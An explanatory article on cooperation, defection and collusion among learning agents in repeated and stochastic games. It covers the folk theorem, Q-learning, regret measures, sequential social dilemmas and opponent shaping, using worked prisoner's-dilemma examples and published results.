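# Cooperation, competition and collusion among learning agents in repeated and stochastic games

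## What are repeated and stochastic games, and when do they reward cooperation?

Two sellers in the same market, or two fleets fishing the same ground, meet repeatedly. Each could earn more today by undercutting the other or taking a bigger catch, but if both do, prices collapse or the fish run out. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, models such relationships in two ways. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times and can react to what happened before. In a stochastic game, their actions also change the situation they face next, as this year's fishing changes how many fish are left next year.

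Some players are now computer programs that learn as they play, such as pricing software and agents built on large language models. Learning agents can settle into mutual defection, steady cooperation, exploitation of one by the other, or collusion against customers. The theory of repeated and stochastic games cannot predict which of these will occur, but it shows which outcomes patient players could sustain once they reached them.

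### A single round

The simplest kind of game has a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. With two players the payoffs fit into a table, the payoff matrix. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the row player's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
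| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1. Games with this structure are social dilemmas. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto efficient. The outcomes that give one player 5 and the other 0 are efficient, so an efficient outcome can be unfair.

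A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst a partner can do is defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1, so each player's minimax value is 1. No equilibrium, whether the game lasts one round or many, can give a player an average payoff below their minimax value.

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a team game, everyone receives the same payoff, so the only difficulty is finding the best joint action. All other games, including the prisoner's dilemma, are called general-sum and mix common and opposed interests. The COCO value, a rule for dividing gains, starts by splitting a two-player game into a team part and a zero-sum part.

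### Why meeting again can help

When the two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, each weights the next round's payoff by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A payoff t rounds ahead therefore counts γ^t times as much as one in the current round. The factor can represent impatience or the probability of another round.

Suppose both play grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. Keeping to it earns 3 in every round, a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 5 once and then 1 for ever, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

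3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating and the payoff in each later round, when both players defect. The threat is credible because once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by stopping. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it remains an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if the players followed it. A pair of grim trigger strategies meets that standard. As Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) recount in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, the economist James Friedman proved the general version. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that all of them prefer to some one-round Nash equilibrium by threatening to return to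 that equilibrium permanently.

Under grim trigger, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. A shorter punishment would let the players recover, but it works only if they are more patient. With these payoffs, a defector gains 2 and then loses 2 in every round of punishment. If both players defect for two rounds and then start afresh, deterring defection requires γ + γ² to be at least 1, so γ must be about 0.62 or more. One round of punishment would offset the gain only at γ = 1. The popular rule win-stay, lose-shift has players cooperate if their last choices matched and defect if they differed. It punishes a defection for only one round, so it doesn't deter defection when γ is below 1.

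Win-stay, lose-shift does better under other payoffs. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Grim trigger there requires γ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift requires γ > c/(b − c), which a γ below 1 can satisfy whenever b is more than twice c.

Tit-for-tat, the best-known alternative, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, note that it limits exploitation, does well with other conditional cooperators, lets cooperation resume after an accident, and is simple enough for a partner to see that cooperation is worthwhile. It requires slightly more patience than grim trigger here. A partner can alternate between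 defecting and cooperating to get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and steady cooperation does at least as well only when γ is at least 2/3.

Two tit-for-tat players don't reliably return to cooperation after a mistake. If one defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other indefinitely and average about 2.5 per round instead of 3. Generous tit-for-tat restores cooperation by forgiving some defections at random.

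Two patient tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium but not in a subgame-perfect one. As long as both have always cooperated, neither gains by switching strategies, and unconditional cooperation would earn exactly the same. But after an accidental defection by the other, a player with γ above 2/3 earns more by continuing to cooperate than by starting the cycle of retaliation that tit-for-tat prescribes. This matters for agents that explore at random, because they will sometimes defect by accident. There is some confusion in the literature about this. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, and Geng and colleagues reach the same conclusion for learning agents.

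Cooperation of this kind depends on there being no known last round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they defect in it because nothing follows. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that experiments nonetheless find cooperation in long finite games. In one explanation they examine, a small probability that a player is "crazy" and will punish even against their own interest can be enough to support cooperation until near the end. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) presents a more practical remedy, using deposits that players can get back to restore cooperation in finitely repeated games. It suggests that the scheme also works for a common resource whose stock depends on earlier harvests.

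### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of the table's cells, and individually rational if it gives each player more than the minimax value. The folk theorem, which circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, states that every pair meeting both conditions is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough.

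Fudenberg and Maskin strengthened the result to subgame-perfect equilibrium. With two players, no further condition is necessary. After any deviation, both players hold each other to the minimax value for a set number of rounds and then return to the agreed path. A deviation during the punishment restarts the count. Three or more players may be unable to all punish each other at once, so the others must punish the deviator together, and they need an incentive to do so. In the proof, the punishers receive a small bonus afterwards.

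That works only if the group can reward one member separately from another, so the theorem for three or more players requires the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Fudenberg and Maskin give a counterexample without this condition, in which three players always receive identical payoffs. The minimax value is 0, but every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players at least 1/4, however patient they are.

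In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem allows many different equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate and get 3 each per round. In another, one player defects every second round while the other always cooperates, so they average about 4 and 1.5. The exploited player keeps cooperating because refusing would lead to perpetual defection and a payoff of only 1. In the most unequal equilibria, one player averages close to 4.33 while the other gets barely more than 1. Perpetual defection is also an equilibrium, at every discount factor.

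The folk theorem identifies the outcomes that patient players can sustain, but it does not predict which of them will occur. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give this as the reason to study learning, since a continuum of equilibria does not indicate where a population will end up. Allowing a small probability that players are irrational does not narrow the outcomes either. Fudenberg and Maskin prove for two players that, however small this probability is, varying the kind of irrationality can produce any of the infinite game's individually rational outcomes in a long finite game. For learning agents, the learning process selects among the equilibria.

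### When actions change the game

A repeated game assumes that a bad round leaves no trace except in the players' memories. Fish stocks and customer bases are not like that. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced a model that drops the assumption, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. In the formulation of Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, a stochastic game consists of:

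- a finite set of players and a finite set of states;
- a set of actions for each player, whose simultaneous choices form a joint action;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after joint action a;
- a reward function for each player, which depends on the state and the joint action and can also depend on the next state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1.

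A stochastic game with a single state is a repeated game, and one with a single player is a Markov decision process, the usual model of one agent acting in an uncertain environment.

Suppose two fleets share a fishing ground that is either rich or depleted. In the rich state, they play the prisoner's dilemma above. In the depleted state, every payoff is a fifth as large, so each fleet gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1. The ground is rich next season if both fleets cooperate and depleted if either defects.

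The first policy is to cooperate when the ground is rich and defect when it is depleted. A player who defects once now earns 5 and then 0.2 in every later round, so cooperation can be sustained when γ ≥ 5/12. This is slightly easier to meet than the earlier threshold of 1/2 because the penalty is harsher. But like grim trigger, the policy cannot recover from a single lapse, which leaves the ground depleted for good.

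More surprisingly, "always cooperate" can also be stable here, although in the ordinary repeated game a partner can defect against it for ever without penalty. A fleet that defects in the rich state gains 2 this season but depletes the ground for the next, when even mutual cooperation yields 0.6 instead of 3. That loss of 2.4 is enough to offset the gain if γ is at least 5/6. Neither fleet has to retaliate or remember what the other did. Geng and colleagues derive the general conditions for a two-state donation game with the same transitions. If cooperation has cost c and gives benefit b_A in the good state and b_B in the bad one, the grim-like policy is stable when γ > c/b_A, and unconditional cooperation when γ > c/(b_A − b_B). The second condition depends on how much worse the bad state is, so unconditional cooperation is harder to sustain when the resource degrades only mildly.

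Cooperation requires a record of past conduct, which the current state may not provide. Shapley proved that two-player zero-sum stochastic games have an equilibrium in which each player's behaviour depends only on the current state, and Duke University's *repeated games* lecture slides credit Fink (1964) with proving that such equilibria exist more generally. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium is perpetual defection, because the game has only one state and a policy that looks only at the state cannot react to what the other player has done. In the fishery, the stock itself is the record. Elsewhere the agent needs a memory, as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out for two games played from screen images, where the current image does not show how the partner behaved earlier.

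In a stochastic game with a rich environment, cooperation is a long sequence of moves rather than a single action labelled "cooperate". An agent has to work out from the consequences of those moves whether its partner is cheating.

Knowing the state can help players cooperate, though it does not always. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, simulated populations of 100 players who tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 1.8 in the good state and 1.3 in the bad one, and the players did not discount the future. In one game, any defection led to the bad state for a single round. Players who could see the state learned to cooperate, while players who could not mostly defected. This is because plain win-stay, lose-shift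 is an equilibrium only if the benefit in the good state is above 2, while a version that treats the two states differently can be one at a lower benefit.

Kleshnina and colleagues then changed one detail, so that leaving the bad state required at least one player to cooperate. Now populations cooperated most when nobody could see the state. Plain win-stay, lose-shift had become an equilibrium, and seeing the state mainly allowed near-copies of it to spread by drift, which then let defectors invade. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because they come from imitation rather than individual learning, but the effect of seeing the state was sensitive to a single transition.

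In a stochastic game, a deviator can change the state as well as gain an immediate payoff, so there are many more ways to cheat. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that the folk theorem still holds under conditions that Renault and Ziliotto (2014) summarise in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*. The set of long-run feasible payoffs and the players' long-run minimax values must not depend on the starting state, and the feasible set must have full dimension. The fishery meets these conditions. From either state, the fleets can reach the rich ground by cooperating once, and a hostile partner can hold a fleet to 0.2 in the long run. Very patient fleets can therefore sustain any feasible division that gives each more than 0.2.

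Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, extend the theorem to players who see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions. Their version requires a stronger condition, that no single player can prevent the game from reaching any of its states. The fishery doesn't meet this condition because one fleet can keep the fishing ground depleted forever.

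The analogy with repeated games breaks down when moves are irreversible. Renault and Ziliotto construct a game in which player 1 can stop at once and take 1/2 per round, leaving player 2 with nothing. If player 1 goes on, player 2 can stop and take 1/2 in the same way. If both go on, player 1 receives one unit per round until they make a permanent switch, after which player 2 receives it. Neither will go on for less than half of the discounted total, so the switch must come after exactly N rounds, where the discount factor γ satisfies γ^N = 1/2. If a whole number N satisfies this condition, both players can earn 1/2; otherwise, player 1 gets 1/2 and player 2 gets nothing. The two cases keep alternating as γ approaches 1, so there is no level of patience beyond which only one of them occurs.

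A state that changes slowly causes a milder version of the problem. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) study players who interact often while the state changes rarely, so the starting state still affects what they can achieve.

### How an agent learns a policy

The equilibrium calculations above assume that players know the game and can work out the consequences of every plan. A reinforcement-learning agent instead improves by trial and error. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The value function, V(s), is the agent's expected discounted total reward from state s onwards when all players follow their given policies. The Q function, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total reward when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with the other players following theirs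 throughout.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the partner plays grim trigger. After a history of mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. An agent with accurate Q values would cooperate if its observations include whether anyone has defected.

Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. The agent keeps a table of Q values, and after taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes the update

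Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The bracket is the gap between what the agent has just experienced, plus its best estimate of what follows, and its old estimate. Usually the agent picks the action with the highest Q value, and with a small probability ε it tries one at random, since otherwise it might never find out that a neglected action is better.

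Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters in small steps, in the direction that raises the agent's expected return. The parameters might be, for example, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Actor–critic methods also learn a value function to guide these steps.

Wolfe and Plotkin derive the gradient for the donation game when each player reacts only to the partner's last move. Let b be the benefit an agent receives when its partner cooperates, and let ρ be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Each extra act of cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises it by bρ through the partner's response. The gradient therefore makes the agent more cooperative when ρ exceeds c/b and less cooperative when ρ is below c/b. The calculation holds ρ fixed during each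 step, even though the partner may be updating its own policy at the same time.

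## Why do agents that learn independently often end in mutual defection?

A naive learner tries to improve its own payoff while treating its partner's policy as fixed. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, although each would earn more if both cooperated.

### Following the payoff gradient

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in every round and its partner with probability q, whatever happened before. With the payoffs used so far (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects), the agent's expected payoff per round is

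3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

The derivative with respect to p is −(1 + q), which is negative for every q, so gradient learning always lowers p. The partner's q falls for the same reason. With a learning rate of η, each step lowers both probabilities by at least η, so both agents reach pure defection within about 1/η steps, wherever they start.

Suppose both agents start by cooperating with probability 0.9 and the step size η is 0.01. Each earns 2.89 per round. The first step lowers both probabilities to 0.881. If only one agent had moved, its payoff would have risen to about 2.93, but because both move, both payoffs fall to about 2.87. After 64 steps both agents always defect and earn 1 each. Each agent's gradient omits the effect on its partner's payoff. A small increase in an agent's probability of cooperating, p, lowers its own payoff by at most 2 per unit of p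 and raises its partner's by at least 3.

As in the donation game, the sign can reverse if the partner reciprocates. Let the partner cooperate with probability ρ after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. The partner's average rate of cooperation is then q = ρp, which rises with p, and the derivative of the agent's long-run average payoff becomes

−(1 + q) + ρ(4 − p) = 4ρ − 1 − 2ρp.

The first term on the left is the old loss, and the second is the value of the extra cooperation the agent gets in return. Against tit-for-tat, ρ is 1 and the derivative is 3 − 2p, which is always positive. Any ρ above 1/2 leads the agent to full cooperation, and any ρ below 1/4 leads it to full defection. Between those values, the agent settles on a mixture, such as p = 0.75 when ρ is 0.4.

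A naive learner can therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates, but two learners starting from scratch usually don't learn to cooperate with each other.

### Regret

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee about regret, which compares what an agent earned with what it could have earned. The usual version is external regret. If a_t and b_t are the moves of the agent and its partner in round t, and u is the agent's payoff, external regret after T rounds is

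R(T) = max over a of Σ u(a, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t).

The first sum is the total from playing the best single action every round against the moves the partner actually made. An algorithm has no external regret if R(T)/T shrinks to zero or below. This standard makes sense when the environment doesn't react to the agent, as in the weather forecasting example in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018).

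In the prisoner's dilemma, vanishing external regret per round forces defection. Each time the agent cooperates, it forgoes 2 if its partner cooperated and 1 if its partner defected. Its regret is therefore at least the number of rounds in which it cooperated, so if regret per round vanishes, the share of cooperative rounds does too. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium in the repeated game, yet their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

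This happens because external regret takes the partner's moves as given. Arora and colleagues use another measure, policy regret, which asks what a fixed action would have earned if the agent had played it throughout and the partner had reacted. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures give opposite verdicts:

| Agent's behaviour | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
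| **Always cooperates** | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The cooperator's external regret is 200 because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. No agent could have earned that, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first round.

Replacing external regret with policy regret doesn't by itself produce cooperation, however. Arora and colleagues prove that if both players use stable algorithms with no external regret, they also have no policy regret. An algorithm is stable if the partner's last few moves barely change what it does next, as is true of several standard methods. Two such learners drift into defection, and neither would gain from a few rounds of cooperation because the other would hardly respond.

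Liu and colleagues compare the agent with strategies that can respond to the history of play. Mutual tit-for-tat does well by this standard, because a player who deviates can gain at most 2, by defecting in the last round. But no algorithm can keep this kind of regret low against every partner. In one of their counterexamples, the partner bases all its later play on the agent's first move, and the agent cannot know beforehand which move will lead the partner to cooperate. Their guarantees therefore assume that the influence of past rounds fades over time.

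### When both agents are learning

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles for agents that learn independently, the first of which is non-stationarity. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the same action in the same state has the same consequences, on average, throughout training. A partner that is also learning violates this assumption because its behaviour changes. Defection may earn a high reward against a partner that hasn't yet learned to retaliate, but once the partner has learned, the agent's estimate of that reward will be out of date.

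The other obstacle is equilibrium selection. The folk theorem allows many outcomes, and restricting the agents' memory still leaves several. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) studies agents that remember only the previous round. Three symmetric policies can then reproduce themselves under Q-learning: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift. The last two sustain cooperation, but only if the agents are patient enough and explore rarely.

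Early exploration favours defection, because a partner that chooses at random doesn't reciprocate cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues note that when both agents choose entirely at random, always defecting is the only policy consistent with the values they learn. By the time exploration declines, both may have learned to defect, and neither then gains by cooperating alone.

Giving agents a longer memory does not by itself prevent mutual defection. Weis and colleagues trained neural-network agents that took in the whole history of a 100-round game. Agents that trained only against each other still ended in mutual defection, but those that played half their games against randomly drawn fixed strategies learned to cooperate. Weis and colleagues attribute this cooperation to opponent shaping, in which agents steer how their partners adapt.

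### Sequential social dilemmas

In a stochastic game, an agent may have to learn how to cooperate or defect while it learns which of the two gives the higher payoff. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a class of games for studying this. A stochastic game is a sequential social dilemma if it has a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose long-run payoffs form a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, or an even mixture of exploiting and being exploited. Agents must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed, if exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, or fear, if mutual defection gives a higher payoff than cooperating with a defector.

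"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" studies two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival for a while but earn nothing directly. The paper measures defection by how often agents fire while both are in play. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and each wolf close enough at the capture receives a reward, which is larger if both are. The paper measures cooperation by the average number of wolves per capture. Each agent is a separate deep Q-network, a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table.

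After 40 million training steps in Gathering, agents fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, wolves hunted together more when the group reward was larger or the capture radius was wider.

Leibo and colleagues then took policies from the more peaceful and more aggressive training conditions, played them against each other, and put the average rewards in a two-by-two payoff table. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced games of chicken, in which greed is the only motive to defect, and stag hunts, in which the only motive is fear.

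Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, even when the two games' payoff tables had the same structure. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each skill is to learn, which a payoff table does not show. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

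More patient agents, those with higher discount factors, also defected more in both games, whereas in the folk theorem patience makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival yields extra apples only later. The agents' policies also depended only on their current view, so they could not remember earlier aggression and punish it.

These networks were small by current standards, so the results are best read as early evidence about what affects learning. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, have since provided a faster set of such environments. To check that each one is a social dilemma, they use Schelling diagrams, which plot what cooperators and defectors earn as the number of other cooperators changes.

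### Q-learners that reach cooperation

Independent learning does not always end in defection. Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners with one round of memory can start from always defecting and learn win-stay, lose-shift. Their two agents share a single Q table, and each uses it from its own point of view.

Win-stay, lose-shift must first be stable, which it is not with the payoffs used so far. Suppose instead that exploiting a cooperator pays 4, so that a defector gains 1 and then loses 2 in the round of punishment. Any γ above 1/2 is then high enough. With γ at 0.9 and no exploration, learning proceeds as follows:

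1. Both agents defect repeatedly. Their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the table initially gives cooperation in that state a higher value, say 15, they eventually try it.
2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation approaches about 19.5, the discounted total from continuing to alternate. If the table initially gives cooperation there a higher value, say 25, they switch to that too.
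3. They cooperate in every round, and the estimated value of doing so rises towards 30.

The result depends heavily on the starting values. In this example, the first must lie between 10 and 19.5 and the second between 19.5 and 30. Such values are called optimistic because they make untried cooperation look better than the agents' current payoffs. The result also depends on the shared table, which makes both agents switch to cooperation in the same round, so neither has to cooperate first against a partner that is still defecting.

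When the agents explore a little, the proof guarantees only that they probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternation in step 2. Bertrand and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 steps for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate, with γ at 0.6 and optimistic starting values. Cooperation was most frequent when both rates were small, and it disappeared when agents explored with probability 0.2.

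Training can also produce the starting values. In another experiment, Bertrand and colleagues first trained a deep Q-network against a random player for 500 iterations, which taught it to defect. They then had it play against itself while exploration fell from 1/2 to 0.01. It reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

The proof does not cover agents with separate tables. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which such agents kept changing strategies but played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that when pricing agents have separate tables, the actions they happen to explore can lock in either a high price or the competitive one.

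Some Q-learners cooperate even though they can't remember the previous round and so can't punish defection. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) reviews evidence that this happens because a Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. During mutual defection, the estimated value of defecting falls while the estimate for cooperating stays the same. If both agents switch to cooperating at about the same time, both get higher rewards than they did from mutual defection, and their updated estimates keep them cooperating for a while. In Conjeaud's simulations, agents with suitable exploration rates alternated between phases of mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

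This kind of cooperation is fragile. Conjeaud proves that if one agent never explores and the other always explores at a fixed rate, the first settles on defection. The second also defects most of the time, but because it occasionally cooperates at random, it earns less than the payoff from mutual defection. When the people deploying the agents can choose the exploration rates, both agents still earn more in equilibrium than under constant mutual defection. But the chosen rates tend to be higher than is best for the two jointly, because an agent that explores more discovers sooner that defection is profitable and can exploit the other until it learns to defect too.

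### Unequal learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin found that agents can learn to cooperate without optimistic starting values or random exploration. They simulated 2,500 agents that played the donation game against everyone in the population, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1/2. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. It adjusted both by following the gradient of its average payoff.

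When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it approached generous tit-for-tat, in which agents almost always return cooperation and forgive about half of defections. This strategy gives nearly the highest payoff the population could achieve.

The initial strategies were random, so the average agent did not reciprocate, and at first the gradient lowered every agent's probability of cooperating, both after cooperation and after defection. Fast learners soon became defectors. Slow learners had changed less, so some were still very likely to return cooperation. When nearly everyone defects, there is little cooperation to respond to, so the gradient mainly reduces forgiveness and barely changes the response to cooperation. These slow learners therefore stopped forgiving defection but kept returning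 cooperation. Once there were enough of them, cooperating with the population gave a higher payoff than defecting, and the others followed.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that began with varied rates still reached cooperation when they gave every agent the same, sufficiently low rate, and one that began with equal rates still ended in defection when they introduced variation. The outcome depended on how much reciprocity survived the collapse. They proved that the equal-rate population could no longer avoid defection after step 1,900, but their evidence that cooperation rises under varied rates comes from simulation.

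After Wolfe and Plotkin moved some agents away from generous tit-for-tat, populations with varied rates regained strong reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while populations with equal rates regained it in none of their 500.

It is less clear how far this applies to a few learning agents in a market. The benefit of cooperation must be large enough relative to its cost, and the initial population must contain some strong reciprocators. Results were mixed in populations of 10 and nearly deterministic in populations of 1,000. Small random changes to the updates also led to cooperation in a large population with equal rates, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection.

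### Choosing and recognising partners

The network that determines which agents meet also affects whether they cooperate. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 deep Q-learning agents on the prisoner's dilemma. In one set of experiments, each agent met random neighbours in a network and saw only the neighbour's previous action. In random networks where each pair had more than a 20% chance of a link, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. When an agent has many neighbours and cooperates in one game, it is less likely to meet the same strategy in the next, which has much the same effect as a lower discount factor.

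Among networks with the same number of links, mutual defection was also more common in those with a shorter average path between agents, so the number of neighbours is not the full explanation. Son and colleagues suggest that shorter paths let defection spread through the population more quickly.

In a second set of experiments, any agent could choose any other as a partner, and a separate network learned which choices earned more reward. Son and colleagues varied whether agents saw a partner's last 1, 5 or 10 actions and whether they also saw a number identifying the partner. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times. Without the number, mutual cooperation became prevalent, and its final level did not differ significantly with the length of the history. Cooperation took longer to develop with longer histories, because defectors could pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents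 that retaliate.

When agents saw only one past action, also seeing the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions. With 5 or 10 past actions, cooperation was above 50%, and the difference from the runs without identity was no longer clear. The results support the general claim in the paper's abstract that identity hinders cooperation, but only for the shortest history.

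Son and colleagues attribute the effect to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. A defector needs to learn only that one particular partner is easy to exploit, while a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately whether to retaliate against each one. When agents judge partners by their conduct rather than their identity, they can apply what they learn from one defector to the next.

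Identity information had a similar effect in the experiments by Weis and colleagues, but for a different reason. Agents that trained with a mixture of partners learned to cooperate when they had to work out from the history of play whom they were facing. When the agents received that information at the start of each game, they ended in mutual defection, because they no longer needed to learn how to adapt to a partner during play.

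## Can an agent that anticipates its partner's learning bring about cooperation?

Naive learners ignore how their own behaviour affects what a learning partner will do later. Opponent shaping uses this effect to steer the partner. Two agents that use the same shaping method often end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but these methods can also exploit naive learners.

### Anticipating one step

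Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted returns, which depend on both. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

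Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner with learning rate η would take next. For a small step, the expression is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁. Its derivative with respect to θ₁ gives the direction of the LOLA update:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive gradient. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ is how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* explains the product of these two factors as a measure of how the agent can change the partner's learning step to its own benefit. Foerster and colleagues simplify the formula slightly by ignoring that ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁.

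A small example shows why the extra term favours reciprocity. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. The agent cooperates with probability x after the partner has cooperated and with probability y after the partner has defected. Take the payoffs used so far (3, 1, 5 and 0), ignore discounting, and start with x, y and q all at 1/2. The two terms are then:

| | Naive gradient | Extra term |
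|---|---|---|
| **x (return cooperation)** | −0.75 | +10.5η |
| **y (forgive defection)** | −0.75 | −14η |

The naive gradient lowers both probabilities, x and y, because cooperating always reduces the agent's payoff in the current round. The extra term pushes x up, since a higher x makes cooperation more profitable for the partner. It pushes y down, since a higher y means the partner receives more cooperation even after defecting, which makes cooperating less profitable for it. If η is above about 0.07, the agent learns to return cooperation and to stop forgiving defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

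This works only if the agent can react to past moves. If it can only choose a single probability p of cooperating, the extra term is −η(4 − p) with these payoffs, so LOLA would learn to defect faster than a naive learner.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each agent had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When LOLA agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, they played tit-for-tat in 66% of cases and averaged −1.17.

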